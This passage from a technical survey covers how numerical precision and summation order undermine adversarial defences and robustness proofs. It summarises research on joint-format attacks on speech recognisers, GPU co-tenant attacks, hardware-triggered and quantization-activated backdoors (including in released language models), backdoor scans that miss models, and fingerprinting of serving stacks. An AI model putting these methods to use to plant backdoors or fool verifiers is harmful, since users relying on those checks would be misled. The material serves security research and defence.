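| Whisper, FP32 | 100% | 28% | 39% | 56% |

Attacks worked almost perfectly when the formats matched and much less well when they did not. By contrast, moving to bfloat16 stopped no attacks on the image classifier in Guesmi and colleagues' tests. The main reason is probably the attacker's goal. An image attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas here a single wrong word counts as failure. The attack also penalises loud noise, so it tends to add no more than it needs to succeed.

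An attack counted as a failure in this table may still be harmful. When the CTC model ran in BF16, 83% of the attacks failed to produce the attacker's exact sentence, but the word error rate relative to that sentence was only 26%. Much of the malicious command was still in the transcript, and a voice assistant might act on it.

Repeated tries also weaken the defence. If the system picks each format a third of the time, an attacker whose input always works in one format has at least about an 87% chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries. The attacker only has to be able to replay the recording and doesn't need to know anything about the defence.

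Pizarro and colleagues did test an attacker who optimises across all three formats:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · (1/3) · [ L(r_FP32(x + δ), t) + L(r_FP16(x + δ), t) + L(r_BF16(x + δ), t) ]

Here δ is the added noise, t is the attacker's sentence, and c sets how much success matters relative to loudness. This is EOT with only three possible draws, so the attacker can compute the average exactly. Every attack succeeded completely.

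The joint attack added modestly more noise than attacks on a single format. For three CTC models on German speech, its signal-to-noise ratio was 17.4 to 18.8 decibels, compared with 19.0 to 20.0 for the single-format attacks, so its noise was roughly 10% to 30% stronger in amplitude. The comparison is approximate because the joint attack ran for 1,000 steps and the single-format attacks for 4,000.

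The researchers also tried to detect attacks by flagging recordings whose transcripts differed between formats. This detector did no better than guessing against the joint attack. They then combined it with a measure of the model's uncertainty about each piece of text. The strongest combination also did no better than guessing against an attack designed for it, but that attack needed noise about as loud as the speech or a little quieter (a signal-to-noise ratio between −0.5 and 3.6 decibels), which a person could notice if they were in the room.

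Random precision is an older idea in image classification. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a chip that switches at random between 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, for networks adversarially trained at random precisions. On CIFAR-10, one such network had 65% robust accuracy against PGD when the attacker also chose a precision at random, compared with 51% for a full-precision network. Attacking the average output of all the precisions lowered the 65% to 60%. AutoAttack lowered it to 55%, and lowered the full-precision network's accuracy to 47%. The gain against the strongest attack tried was therefore at most about 7 points, and some of that may come from the different training. Fu and colleagues say the defence shows none of the usual symptoms of masked gradients, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues,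 2022) warns that a randomised defence can pass those checks and still depend on masking.

### When the order of a sum is left to chance

Some systems vary unintentionally. Certain GPU routines add partial results in whatever order they finish, so the rounding depends on timing. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this can change a classifier's answer when the input and weights stay the same.

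They began with a linear classifier that adds 1,000 products in double precision and checks whether the total is above a threshold. For inputs exactly on the boundary, the total varied by about ±3 × 10⁻⁹ when they imposed different orders, and by about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹ over 1,000 ordinary runs on an H100 GPU. The label therefore varied as well. When they moved the inputs away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹², the flips stopped after 700 steps in the ordinary runs and after 2,400 steps with imposed orders. (These errors are surprisingly large. With inputs of around 1, different orders of such a sum should agree to within 10⁻¹², so the inputs may have been much larger.)

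An attacker who shares the GPU can influence the order in which its processing units finish. In an external workload attack, the attacker does this by running a separate program that multiplies large matrices while the classifier runs. An automated search tried matrix sizes between 1,000 and 10,000 and kept the one that most often produced the desired label. With that size, borderline inputs received the label at least 82.7% of the time.

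This attacker leaves x unchanged and chooses part of the execution environment E. They need to see only the output labels, but the search used 100 rounds of 1,000 runs, and the attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU as the model. Cloud providers do divide GPUs among customers, and the researchers point out that another customer's program could have the same effect by accident.

They then tested graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers connected by citations, by summing information from each item's neighbours. A popular software library for these networks uses order-dependent sums by default. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 500 for one architecture, averaged over 100 trained copies. The workload attack counts as successful on an input only if it causes an error in at least 75% of runs.

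| Change to the input | Deterministic sums | Ordinary variation | Background workload | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 348 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Targeted, 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |

Ordinary variation made no difference to these averages. Under the stated rule, an input counts as misclassified if any one of 10,000 runs gets it wrong. If the table follows that rule, an attacker would gain almost nothing by repeating an input many times in the hope of a favorable order.

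The paper's headline figure is that standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%, which the text attributes to the workload attack combined with the targeted attack at 0.01. The table shows a smaller effect, a fall from 316 correct answers to 303, which is 2.6 percentage points or 4.1% of the original 316. No other workload result for this network shows a larger fall in points.

The last column comes from a search over summation orders. A permutation matrix P rearranges the terms of each sum before the network adds them. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic but alters the rounding. The search holds the input fixed and looks for the most damaging order:

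maximise, over permutations P, L(r(P, x), y)

Permutations are discrete, so the researchers replace P with a smooth approximation, improve it by gradient steps, convert it to the nearest valid permutation, and check whether the network now gets x wrong. This is the worst-draw measure from the earlier table. This search takes much less computation than repeating the same run tens of thousands of times to try to find a rare order.

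The search allows additions to occur in any order, which may overstate how much the results vary in practice. A real GPU starts its work in a partly regular pattern, and the linear classifier's ordinary runs covered less than a third of the range that the imposed orders produced. But ordinary runs on one machine may miss some of the variation. On another NVIDIA GPU, the GH200, the order of additions changed considerably between repeated runs. It also depended on the background load and on how the operator had partitioned the GPU, but capping the power had little effect.

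Shanmugavelu and colleagues call the result a worst-case bound, but it is strictly an estimate, because a gradient search can miss a damaging summation order just as PGD can miss an adversarial input. Such a search therefore cannot support a proof that must hold for an unknown order.

### How much accidental variation matters

Very few natural inputs are close enough to a decision boundary for accidental variation to affect them. The background workload reduced the graph network's correct answers on unaltered inputs by 2 out of 500.

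Adversarial search produces many more borderline inputs. The targeted attack in the table shrinks the gap between the two highest class scores, and it left enough inputs near a tie for the workload to flip 13 more. This does not explain all the results, because random noise at 0.1 also left 13 inputs vulnerable, while PGD at 0.001 left none. The researchers do not explain this pattern.

An attacker who can choose the input gains little from run-to-run variation. If x′ fools the system on only some runs, pushing it slightly further past the boundary will usually make it work on all of them. The attacker needs a favorable rounding error only when the perturbation budget is slightly too small to reach the boundary. Controlling the order of operations is more valuable to someone who cannot alter the input but can run programs on the same GPU.

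The exposure also depends on the software. Routines that add numbers in a fixed order give results that don't depend on timing. Replacing the graph-network library's sums with such routines requires substantial rewriting and may slow the model down. A tester can check whether outputs vary between runs by sending the same borderline inputs several thousand times, on both an idle machine and a busy one.

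## Robustness proofs that assume exact arithmetic, and models built to exploit the difference

Testing cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Given a network, an input x and a budget ε, a verifier is a program that tries to prove that the margin stays positive for every x′ within ε of x. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Verified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier returns "true". It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. But the lower bound holds only for the function the verifier analyzes, which for most verifiers is f.

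### What a verifier proves

A verifier is sound if every property it returns "true" for is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. An attack that returned "true" whenever it found no adversarial example would be complete, because it cannot find one where none exists, but it would not be sound.

Complete verifiers usually convert the question into an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver. This can take a very long time on large networks. Incomplete verifiers save time by calculating bounds on the network's outputs, and return "unknown" if the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

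The simplest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose the margin is 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The margin then ranges from 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. It is always positive, so the network is robust for all those values of a and b. In a deep network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next. They tend to get too wide because IBP ignores that two quantities may depend on the same input. For example, if a is between 0 and 1, IBP computes a range of −1 to 1 for a − a, which is always 0. Stronger methods reduce this problem by passing formulas from layer to layer instead of ranges.

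The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds, so a careful verifier rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. Let ω = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Just above ω, single precision can represent only even numbers. The range for ω + 1 is therefore [ω, ω + 2], which contains the exact sum and anything a single-precision processor could return for that addition. With only two terms, the same range covers both f and r.

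### Why the order of a sum matters to a proof

In a sum of three terms, a range that covers the output of f can exclude an output of r. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always cover the output of f, and practically sound if they cover every output that r can produce. In their example, 1 + 1 + ω, every step is exact when the terms are added from left to right, so IBP gives the single value ω + 2. A machine that starts with ω computes ω + 1, rounds it back to ω, then adds the other 1 and rounds to ω again. This result is outside the verifier's range, although the range is correct for f.

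They prove that interval bound propagation (IBP) can miss a possible output under every standard rounding mode. If the environment allows any order of addition, there is always some input, and some order for the verifier to follow, for which this happens. They also prove that IBP covers the machine's result when it adds in the same order as the machine.

If the order is unknown, a verifier could still be safe by finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Simple rules do not find them. For example, adding ω and three copies of 1.25 from largest to smallest gives ω + 6 with rounding to nearest, while adding the small numbers first gives ω + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard, which would mean no fast method exists for all cases, but do not prove it.

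The stronger methods have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic. Some of them widen each range slightly to allow for rounding, but the widened range can still exclude the machine's result. A machine that starts with ω and adds 1 nine times gets ω, but the widened range for the opposite order lies entirely above ω.

Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, since it would only give a more accurate proof about f. But the errors so far are tiny compared with ω, and they can change a classifier's decision only if its margin is also tiny or if the network subtracts ω again and leaves the error behind.

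### False guarantees for networks that nobody tampered with

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for tiny margins. Their attacker can choose the inputs but not the weights. They trained small robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 2/255. Their search had three steps:

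1. Dim an image that MIPVerify returns as robust until it is only just robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the budget that has the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of about one part in five million to that image for a fixed number of rounds, keep those that lower the margin on the real implementation, and then check whether the label has changed.

They did this for 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The table gives the number of images for which they found a real adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out.

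| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The total is 82 out of 320. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. The failures occurred when the solver ran out of time or its arithmetic differed too much from the implementation's, so the search had to start from an image with a larger margin.

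These false guarantees concern images that Jia and Rinard had dimmed until they were on the edge of being robust. A slightly smaller perturbation budget might have made them true, but Jia and Rinard reject that as a general remedy because nobody has shown how much smaller the budget must be. They did find that looser bounds gave some protection in practice. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones.

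*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether a certifier's bounds are loose enough to absorb rounding errors. The certifier calculates a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes, and certifies an input x at L2 budget ε if its margin is greater than L · ε. It computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray stopped searching after finding 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers, all at budgets between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He also searched around every certified test image at the budgets of 0.141 to 0.3 that earlier researchers had used to evaluate these networks, and found none.

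For an ordinary network in single precision, a proof about f is probably a good guide to r at budgets of practical interest. Murray's negative result comes from a PGD search, which could have missed something, but his explanation is convincing: most test images pass the check by a margin far larger than the possible rounding error.

Rounding inside the verifier can cause worse errors. An appendix to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that rounded L to zero for a small network with tiny weights. The certifier then certified every output at every budget, even for an input at which the two classes were exactly tied.

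### Networks whose behaviour depends on the machine

In each of the following attacks, the attacker must supply the weights, for example by selling the model, uploading it to a public repository or tampering with it before the victim installs it. Jia and Rinard give the example of a company that accepts an outside network only if a verifier proves it robust. An organisation that trains its own network and keeps control of the weights does not face this threat, but it still faces accidental errors, including the few misclassifications that summation order can cause in an untampered network.

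Szász and colleagues added a neuron to an MNIST classifier that computes ω + 1 − ω from left to right. With ω = 2²⁴, the neuron outputs 0 in single precision, because ω + 1 rounds back to ω, and 1 in double precision, which can represent ω + 1 exactly.

The network works normally when the neuron outputs one of these values and mislabels nearly everything when it outputs the other. One version had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single, and a second version had the reverse. The neuron's value doesn't depend on the input, so no amount of testing in the precision where the network works would reveal the problem.

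The outputs of three more networks depend on the order of addition. The one that is hardest for a verifier adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the machine adds ω first, it loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0.

The researchers ran these networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. The easiest of the three misbehaved in five environments. With PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of ten. The middle one misbehaved in one environment, and the hardest in none.

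They then ran eight verifiers on the networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier counts as catching a planted behaviour if it reports 0% verified robust accuracy.

| Verifier | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, middle | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| MN-BaB | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| β-CROWN, three configurations | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
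| GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| RefinePoly | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| DeepZ | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| RefineZono | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

When they missed one, the tools reported verified robust accuracies of 94% to 97%, in line with their results for the untampered classifier.

The failures in the columns differ in severity. In the precision test, most of the tools ran in double precision and were right about f, because the exact value of ω + 1 − ω is 1. They were wrong about single-precision deployments, for which they reported 94% to 97% on a network that gets almost everything wrong. β-CROWN's single-precision result was wrong even about f, because the researchers tested it on the reversed network, which also misbehaves in exact arithmetic. β-CROWN's software ignores rounding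 errors.

The easiest ordering network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so catching it is not evidence of practical soundness either. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the middle network to luck. The hardest network never misbehaved on any real machine they tried, so those deployments do not contradict the proofs. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can list all the orders that a complex system might use. That is reasonable for a guarantee meant to hold anywhere, but a user with one known machine could fairly call it too strict.

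Szász and colleagues say that their networks are "quite obvious to detect" because they contain very large weights unrelated to the input. They wanted to show that f and r can differ completely, and did not try to hide the weights.

Murray shows that an attacker can also obtain false certificates without greatly reducing the network's accuracy. He gave three classifiers large internal values that almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The exact-fraction certifier still certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images at the usual budget, and Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of those 9,549. He also found them for 204 of the certified images (2.5%) in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9%) in CIFAR-10. Since the search can miss adversarial examples, the true numbers may be higher.

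### Backdoors that depend on the GPU

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and that appears only under chosen conditions. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used the type of GPU as the condition. Their attacker supplies the model and knows that the victim uses more than one kind of GPU, perhaps a cheap one for development and a faster one for the finished product. The attacker wants one chosen image to get different labels on the two kinds of GPU, while the model otherwise works as before.

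They tested three image classifiers on five NVIDIA GPU configurations, with 100 attempts for each pair. In single precision, the average success rate for each GPU was at least 94%, with one exception. The attack could not separate an ordinary A100 from an A100 running in a partitioned mode when the model was ResNet-18, because the two gave identical bits. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack worked about as well or better in half precision and bfloat16.

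In a harder version, one GPU had to give the wrong label while all the others gave the right one. Success rates ranged from 64% to 99%, depending on the model and the GPU. A single model could also hold several backdoors. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four unrelated images, but the attack became ineffective with more than four.

These backdoors are much narrower than the planted behaviour in the MNIST networks, which ruined almost every answer. However, they need no conspicuous weights and rely on differences between GPUs that run the same format. Möller and colleagues did not test verifiers. A verifier would probably fail to certify the chosen image, because the attack leaves it almost exactly on a class boundary. But the victim does not know which image to check, and proofs about other images would not reveal it.

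Accidental changes in how the victim runs the model did not protect it reliably. Changing the batch size disabled some backdoors but not others. Running a single-precision model in mixed precision left about 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. Deliberately training the model for one more step on clean data was much more effective, leaving about 6% working in the vision transformer, 0.3% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNet.

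### Backdoor scans after quantization

Users can also scan a supplied model for backdoors, but a scanner that works on the original may not work on the deployed version. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences against a standard backdoor, in which a small white square in the corner of an image makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen class. They used one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset.

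They report that no defence detected the backdoor after INT8 quantization, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. At full precision, only one of the five defences, Neural Cleanse, had detected anything, so the overall detection rate fell only from 2 out of 10 to 0 out of 10.

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would push every image into a given class. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the size of the change was 215.6 for the backdoored class, compared with a median of 282.1. On the INT8 model, the size was 27.9 for every class.

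Missing gradients are probably a better explanation than Pandey and Ye's suggestion that quantization distorts the surface on which the search takes place. Neural Cleanse follows gradients and penalises large changes. If the quantized layers return no usable gradient, only the penalty remains, and the search will shrink the change to the same size for every class. The INT4 results fit this explanation. The researchers simulated 4-bit weights in ordinary floating point, which keeps gradients available, and Neural Cleanse again caught the backdoor in the traffic-sign model, despite the coarser weights. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, but there INT4 had also cut ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

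If so, this is another case of gradient masking, and a defender could probably repair the scan with BPDA by taking gradients from the original model. Pandey and Ye instead advise scanning before quantization. That should work for their backdoor, but they also cite attacks in which the backdoor stays dormant until the victim quantizes the model. A full-precision scan could miss those, so a user would need to scan the model both before and after quantization.

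### What it costs to prove something about r

One response is to make execution deterministic, so that r has a single value for each input. This removes run-to-run variation but does not by itself prove robustness. The owner has to keep the hardware, software and batch size fixed, which may slow execution.

A verifier can then follow the machine's actual order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and its bounds will cover r, by the result of Szász and colleagues. Those details are difficult to learn because some are inside vendors' libraries and chips and have no public documentation. The proof also applies only to that environment. Jia and Rinard note that a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip would invalidate such a guarantee or require a new analysis. They recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

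Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order. Its numbers are whole multiples of a fixed step, so additions are exact as long as the total does not overflow, and an analyst can bound the rounding that remains. Jia and Rinard describe a version that could also run on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Suppose the implementation's error is never more than E, and

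s₀s₁ > 2E

Rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ then recovers the exact answer, whatever order the machine added the terms in. The drawback is a coarser network, which may need retraining and needs its own proof. Jia and Rinard also noted that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones.

The fourth option is to leave the order unknown and allow for the worst error it could cause. Murray uses a standard result from numerical analysis. Apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero, the computed sum of n products differs from the exact one by at most

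[(1 + u)ⁿ − 1] · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

in any order, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for single precision. For ω + 1 − ω, the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵, so the limit is about 6. The exact answer is 1, so the bound covers both 0 and 1, and a verifier that used it would not miss the planted behaviour. It doesn't have to find the most damaging order, which is the step that Szász and colleagues suspect is intractable.

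Murray carries this bound through the layers to get a limit on the error in the margin, once at x itself (E₁) and once for every input within the budget (E₂). He certifies x only if

margin of r at x − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

His certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found, including those for the tampered networks, and it takes a few milliseconds per input. The table gives the verified robust accuracy of four networks in single precision. The last column uses measurements from a double-precision run of the same network to tighten the error limits. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset.

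| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the larger loss there to the images rather than the size of the network, because a handwriting classifier with the same architecture lost less than one point. The error limits grow with the overall magnitude of the input, and CIFAR-10 images have a large magnitude relative to the budget he used.

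The method certified nothing in half precision. It also covers only fully connected networks, not convolution or attention layers, and assumes that the processor rounds each operation separately to the stated format, which NVIDIA's tensor cores do not do. So a proof that holds for any summation order is now practical for small networks in single precision, but not in the lower-precision formats that companies use to run most large models.

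A more direct approach is to use general software-checking tools to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows how hard this is. On 912 tasks, without extra models of the mathematical library functions, a tool called ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct verdicts but also 121 wrong ones.

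## How an attacker can identify the implementation or do without knowing it

An implementation that blocks replayed attacks stops being a useful defence once attackers identify it or find an attack that works without knowing it. If they can query the system, they may be able to identify the implementation from its answers. Otherwise, they can prepare one attack that works on every implementation the system is likely to use.

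### Why outputs identify the machine

Numerical errors can help an attacker identify the kernel because a given kernel usually makes the same error on the same input, while another kernel makes a different one. Near a class boundary, such an error can change the model's answer, as it did for the question about the 1966 World Cup.

Implementation fingerprinting identifies the hardware or software running a model from differences in the model's answers. An attacker with copies of the candidate systems records how each one answers a set of inputs, then compares the target's answers with the records. If each input had two possible answers and split the remaining candidates evenly, five inputs would identify one system out of 30, since 2⁵ = 32, but real inputs split the candidates less evenly.

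Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, wanted to help customers check whether a provider really uses the GPUs it advertises. An attacker could use the same two methods. One of them relies on border inputs, which two machines label differently. Suppose machines H and H′ currently give an image X the labels y and y′. A variant of PGD changes X to maximise

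L(r_H(X), y′) + L(r_H′(X), y)

so that each machine's scores fit the other machine's label as badly as possible. Computing a border input takes the weights and access to both machines, but using it takes only the label that the target returns.

On image classifiers, border inputs distinguished all the number formats tested on a single GPU. They could not distinguish an RTX8000 from an RTX2080Ti, two similar NVIDIA GPUs whose results matched. An attacker doesn't need to tell these two GPUs apart, because an input that fools one will also fool the other.

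The search for border inputs was unstable on language models and needed too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model for random words, collected the scores of the top candidates for each word, and split every score into sign, exponent and significand. They then trained a classifier to recognise the patterns each configuration leaves in these numbers. This method needs no gradients, but the target has to return scores.

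| What the classifier had to identify | Options | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, number format and attention routine | 18 | 5.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, plus the division of work among GPUs, on SGLang | 16 | 6.3% | 99.1% |
| Number format, for a model absent from the training data | 4 | 25% | 23–60% |

All the errors in the 18-way test involved half precision, where accuracy averaged 68%. The classifier identified every bfloat16 configuration correctly, probably because its coarser rounding leaves larger traces.

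The last row shows how much the attacker needs the weights. Zhang and colleagues call the case in that row black-box and the others white-box, although even their white-box attacker sees only the target's outputs. In this report's terms, their white-box attacker is an unaware attacker who can query.

The batch size also has to match, but customers of a busy service cannot see it. Cost is less of an obstacle, since each configuration took about 60,000 tokens of training data, or less than $3 at the prices the researchers quote.

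### Identification from text alone

Many chat services return no scores. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore worked only with text replies, from 30 combinations of four inference engines, six attention routines and three types of GPU. They wrote four kinds of prompt, each meant to exercise a different part of the system:

- Some prompts ask the model to recall a rare string of characters, which tests word-by-word generation.
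- Yes/no questions test how the system reads the prompt, since the reply is a single token.
- Very long prompts with a number hidden in them make the system read the text in several chunks.
- Requests to repeat a sentence 100 times make it reuse stored results from its cache.

They turned the replies into numbers, such as whether the model recalled the string, and trained separate classifiers for the engine, the attention routine and the GPU. The table shows average accuracy over three small language models. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one.

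| Component | Chance | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention routine | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough for perfect identification, and about 10 were enough to identify the engine reliably. The researchers chose the 113 from nearly 7,000 after collecting every system's answers, so an attacker would first have to collect answers to the larger set from their own copies of the systems. The perfect score required only a lookup, because the classifier already had the answers of the configuration it had to identify.

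Identification was harder in some other tests. When the target used a batch size missing from the training data, accuracy was 90–99% for identifying the engine and 68–97% for the GPU. When the training and test temperatures differed, GPU accuracy fell to 34–42%, barely better than guessing. However, an attacker can estimate the target's temperature by sending the same prompt repeatedly and seeing how much the replies vary.

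Random sampling mainly increases the number of queries an attacker needs to identify the implementation. The researchers collected 50 replies to each prompt, but accuracy levelled off after 10 to 20. With 113 prompts, an attacker would therefore need roughly 1,100 to 2,300 queries instead of 113.

The attacker must know the model and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and build a working copy of every candidate system. Wimbauer and colleagues call this infeasible for proprietary systems such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A hosted service that ran on an approximate multiplier of unpublished design would have the same protection, because the attacker would have nothing to compare it with.

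Fingerprinting is also only a first step toward an attack. Wimbauer and colleagues worry mainly about attackers who learn which engine a service uses and then exploit its known security holes. They did not test whether knowing the engine helps anyone compute better adversarial inputs. The number format probably matters more for computing those inputs, but they did not try to identify it because all their models ran in bfloat16. Zhang and colleagues could tell four formats apart at least 99.5% of the time when they had the model's weights.

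Defenders face a tradeoff, because the implementation differences that most disrupt a replayed attack, such as a change of number format, are generally also the easiest for an attacker to detect. Small differences between GPUs are harder to detect, but an attacker can usually overcome them by pushing the input a little further past the decision boundary.

### What it costs to hide the fingerprint

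The complete remedy would be for every system to compute the same bits, but Wimbauer and colleagues consider this unrealistic at production scale because operators have good reasons to choose different hardware and software. A single operator gains little from deterministic execution alone, because it makes the system's errors more consistent and therefore easier to recognise.

An operator can instead hide the numerical differences by adding noise to the weights or inputs, but the noise has to be strong enough to change some answers that would otherwise be stable. The researchers think most everyday applications could tolerate this, but perhaps not medical decision support. Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the scores, which takes very little computation but does nothing about fingerprints in the text.

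Limits on the number and length of prompts are the easiest measure to introduce and barely affect ordinary users. Attackers can get around them by spreading their queries over several accounts.

### Hidden processing of the input

Image services usually crop, resize or compress a picture before they classify it, and an attacker may not know how. This resembles not knowing the model's arithmetic, and researchers have measured how much it hinders an attack and how quickly the attacker can work out the missing details. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) studied attackers who send images to a classifier and see only the label.

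One standard attack needed an average L2 change of 3.7 to fool an ImageNet classifier without a preprocessor. With a preprocessor in front of the same classifier, it needed 28.5, and neither more iterations nor careful tuning eliminated the difference. The table gives average L2 changes for three attacks in two simpler settings. A smaller change means a stronger attack. Cropping reduced images from 256 to 224 pixels a side, and resizing reduced them from 1,024 to 224 by discarding pixels.

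| Attack | No preprocessing | Cropping, unaware | Cropping, aware | Resizing, unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4.6 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 21.2 |
| Sign-OPT | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 24.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

Geometry accounts for most of this. An unaware attacker changes every pixel, including those the service discards. The L2 length of an evenly spread change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so cropping should increase the length by a factor of 256/224, or about 1.14, and resizing by a factor of 1,024/224, or about 4.6. The measured increases are close to these factors.

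These attackers could query the real system throughout, and their attacks reflected the preprocessing. They still wasted much of their effort because many of their trial changes did not change the input that reached the classifier. Knowing something about r can therefore make a query attack much more efficient.

The aware attacker first finds out which preprocessor the service uses, often in a few hundred queries. They then crop or resize their own image in the same way, run an ordinary attack on the small version, and calculate the smallest change to the full-size image that produces the altered small version. This doesn't work for rounding or JPEG compression, whose outputs are discrete. For these, Sitawarin and colleagues favour trial changes that remain after preprocessing and take gradients through a smooth approximation of the preprocessor, much as BPDA does.

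Attackers who knew the preprocessor did as well as they had against the model without one, and even their least efficient attack beat every attack that didn't account for the preprocessor. An attacker has to identify the preprocessor only once and can then attack any number of images. As with GPUs, the procedure identifies commonly used preprocessors, so an unusual one should take longer to identify.

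An attacker who cannot query the target has to guess its implementation. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that transferred attacks also weaken when the target applies its normal preprocessing. When the target's pipeline is unknown, it recommends, as a safe choice, preparing the attack on images that are resized to the default size of the attacker's own model but not cropped.

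### Attacking every likely implementation at once

An attacker can also hedge by listing the implementations that the target is likely to run and using EOT to find an input that does well on average over them, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The target here always runs the same implementation, but the attacker doesn't know which, whereas a randomized system draws a new one for each query. The joint attack on speech recognition by Pizarro and colleagues covers both cases. It worked every time in single precision, half precision and bfloat16, so concealing which of the three a system uses would not have stopped it.

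Two studies from late 2026 test hedging over much longer lists, but their attackers control a released model or part of one and not the user's input. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes a language model that behaves well as released and badly once a user quantizes it, prunes it or merges its weights with another model's. With θ for the released weights and T for one of these transformations, the attacker minimises

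L_benign(θ) + sum over T of λ_T · L_malicious(T(θ))

where λ_T sets how much each transformation matters. Running every compression tool at every training step would be impractical, so they imitate each family with a cheap random change to the weights. Random noise stands in for quantization. For pruning, they delete the smallest weights or drop whole layers at random. For merging, they shrink the attacker's own changes and add noise to represent the unknown second model.

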